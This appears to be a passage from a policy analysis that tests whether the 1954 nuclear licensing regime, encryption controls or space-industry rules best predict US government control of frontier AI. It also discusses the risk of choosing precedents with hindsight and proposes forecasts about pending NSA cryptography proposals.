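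### Does "nuclear" have to mean a monopoly?

Some defenders of the nuclear comparison would object that the strict definition unfairly judges it by eight unusual years after 1946, when private companies have owned American reactors under federal licences for most of the nuclear age. But a licensing law for AI would fit a comparison with rocket launches, airliners or new medicines about as well. A nuclear comparison based on the 1954 licensing system is therefore testable only if it rests on features that launch licensing lacks.

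| Feature of the 1954 nuclear regime | Equivalent for AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit needed before building a reactor | Permission to train a frontier model | None, though Dario Amodei wants a power to block risky training |
| Government owned the fuel until 1964 | Government owns the advanced chips | No |
| Restricted Data remained secret by law | Important AI findings secret by law | No, though the NSA is reportedly considering clearances for cryptography |
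| AEC could take back fuel or order a plant to run in a declared emergency | A special power to take over computing centres | None, only general laws such as the Defense Production Act |

This looser nuclear precedent has no clear success so far, but two of its features are under discussion. If Congress required permits for training and kept important findings secret, AI would resemble the reactors of 1954 much more than the rockets of 2026. A requirement to get permission before release would fit either comparison.

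The reasons for the 1954 law also give grounds to doubt that state control will increase. Fear of falling behind foreign rivals persuaded Congress to loosen government control in 1954, and President Trump cited the lead over China when he delayed his order on AI in May 2026. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects rivalry with China to make the government take over AI. The effect of rivalry probably depends on whether officials think private firms are winning the race or leaking the technology.

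### Did hindsight choose encryption and space?

The last objection is that the precedents may have been chosen with hindsight. By 2026 people already knew that private companies owned the leading AI models and that the government was using export controls. Anyone looking for precedents then could pick two privately owned industries subject to export controls and claim that they fit better than nuclear weapons.

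Leung and Vermeer chose encryption as a case in 2019 and 2024, before the order to Anthropic, the NSA's review of models and the remote-access rule, so their choice cannot have depended on how those events turned out. But AI companies were already private in 2019, so their private ownership is only weak evidence for the encryption comparison, except that they have stayed private as the technology became more powerful.

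The reply is weaker for space. Leung studied aerospace as a whole, including military aircraft and missiles, and Vermeer left space out. The narrower comparison with launch licences, satellite exports and NASA contracts looks more attractive after the events of 2025 and 2026 than it would have before. The similarities between satellite and chip controls should therefore count for less than if someone had written them down in 2021.

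Each precedent contains many episodes, and a writer can choose the one that best matches the latest news. The encryption precedent includes patent secrecy orders, voluntary review, key-length limits, the Clipper chip and the government's final retreat. The space precedent includes looser and tighter controls, shutter control and dependence on one supplier. If a new event had a 20 per cent chance of resembling any given episode, and there were ten independent episodes, it would have about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of resembling at least one. A resemblance found that way is almost worthless as evidence. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can likewise choose among the secrecy of 1940, the monopoly of 1946, the licences of 1954 and the treaty of 1968.

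The precedents do not fit everything the government has done, which is some reassurance that they were not simply chosen to match the record. Neither encryption nor space would have led anyone to expect the government to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from China, or to use an export order to switch off a product at home. The comparison with NASA's contracts has also fit poorly.

The dispute over cryptography offers a fairer test because the NSA's proposals had not become rules by 7 December 2026, so people can write down forecasts before the government decides, without the benefit of hindsight. If the nuclear precedent holds, the government would impose binding clearances and secrecy on private discoveries. If the encryption precedent holds, foreign researchers would publish similar attacks and the restrictions would loosen, as they did after 1996. Under the ordinary-industry baseline,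 the companies would repair the systems and then publish.
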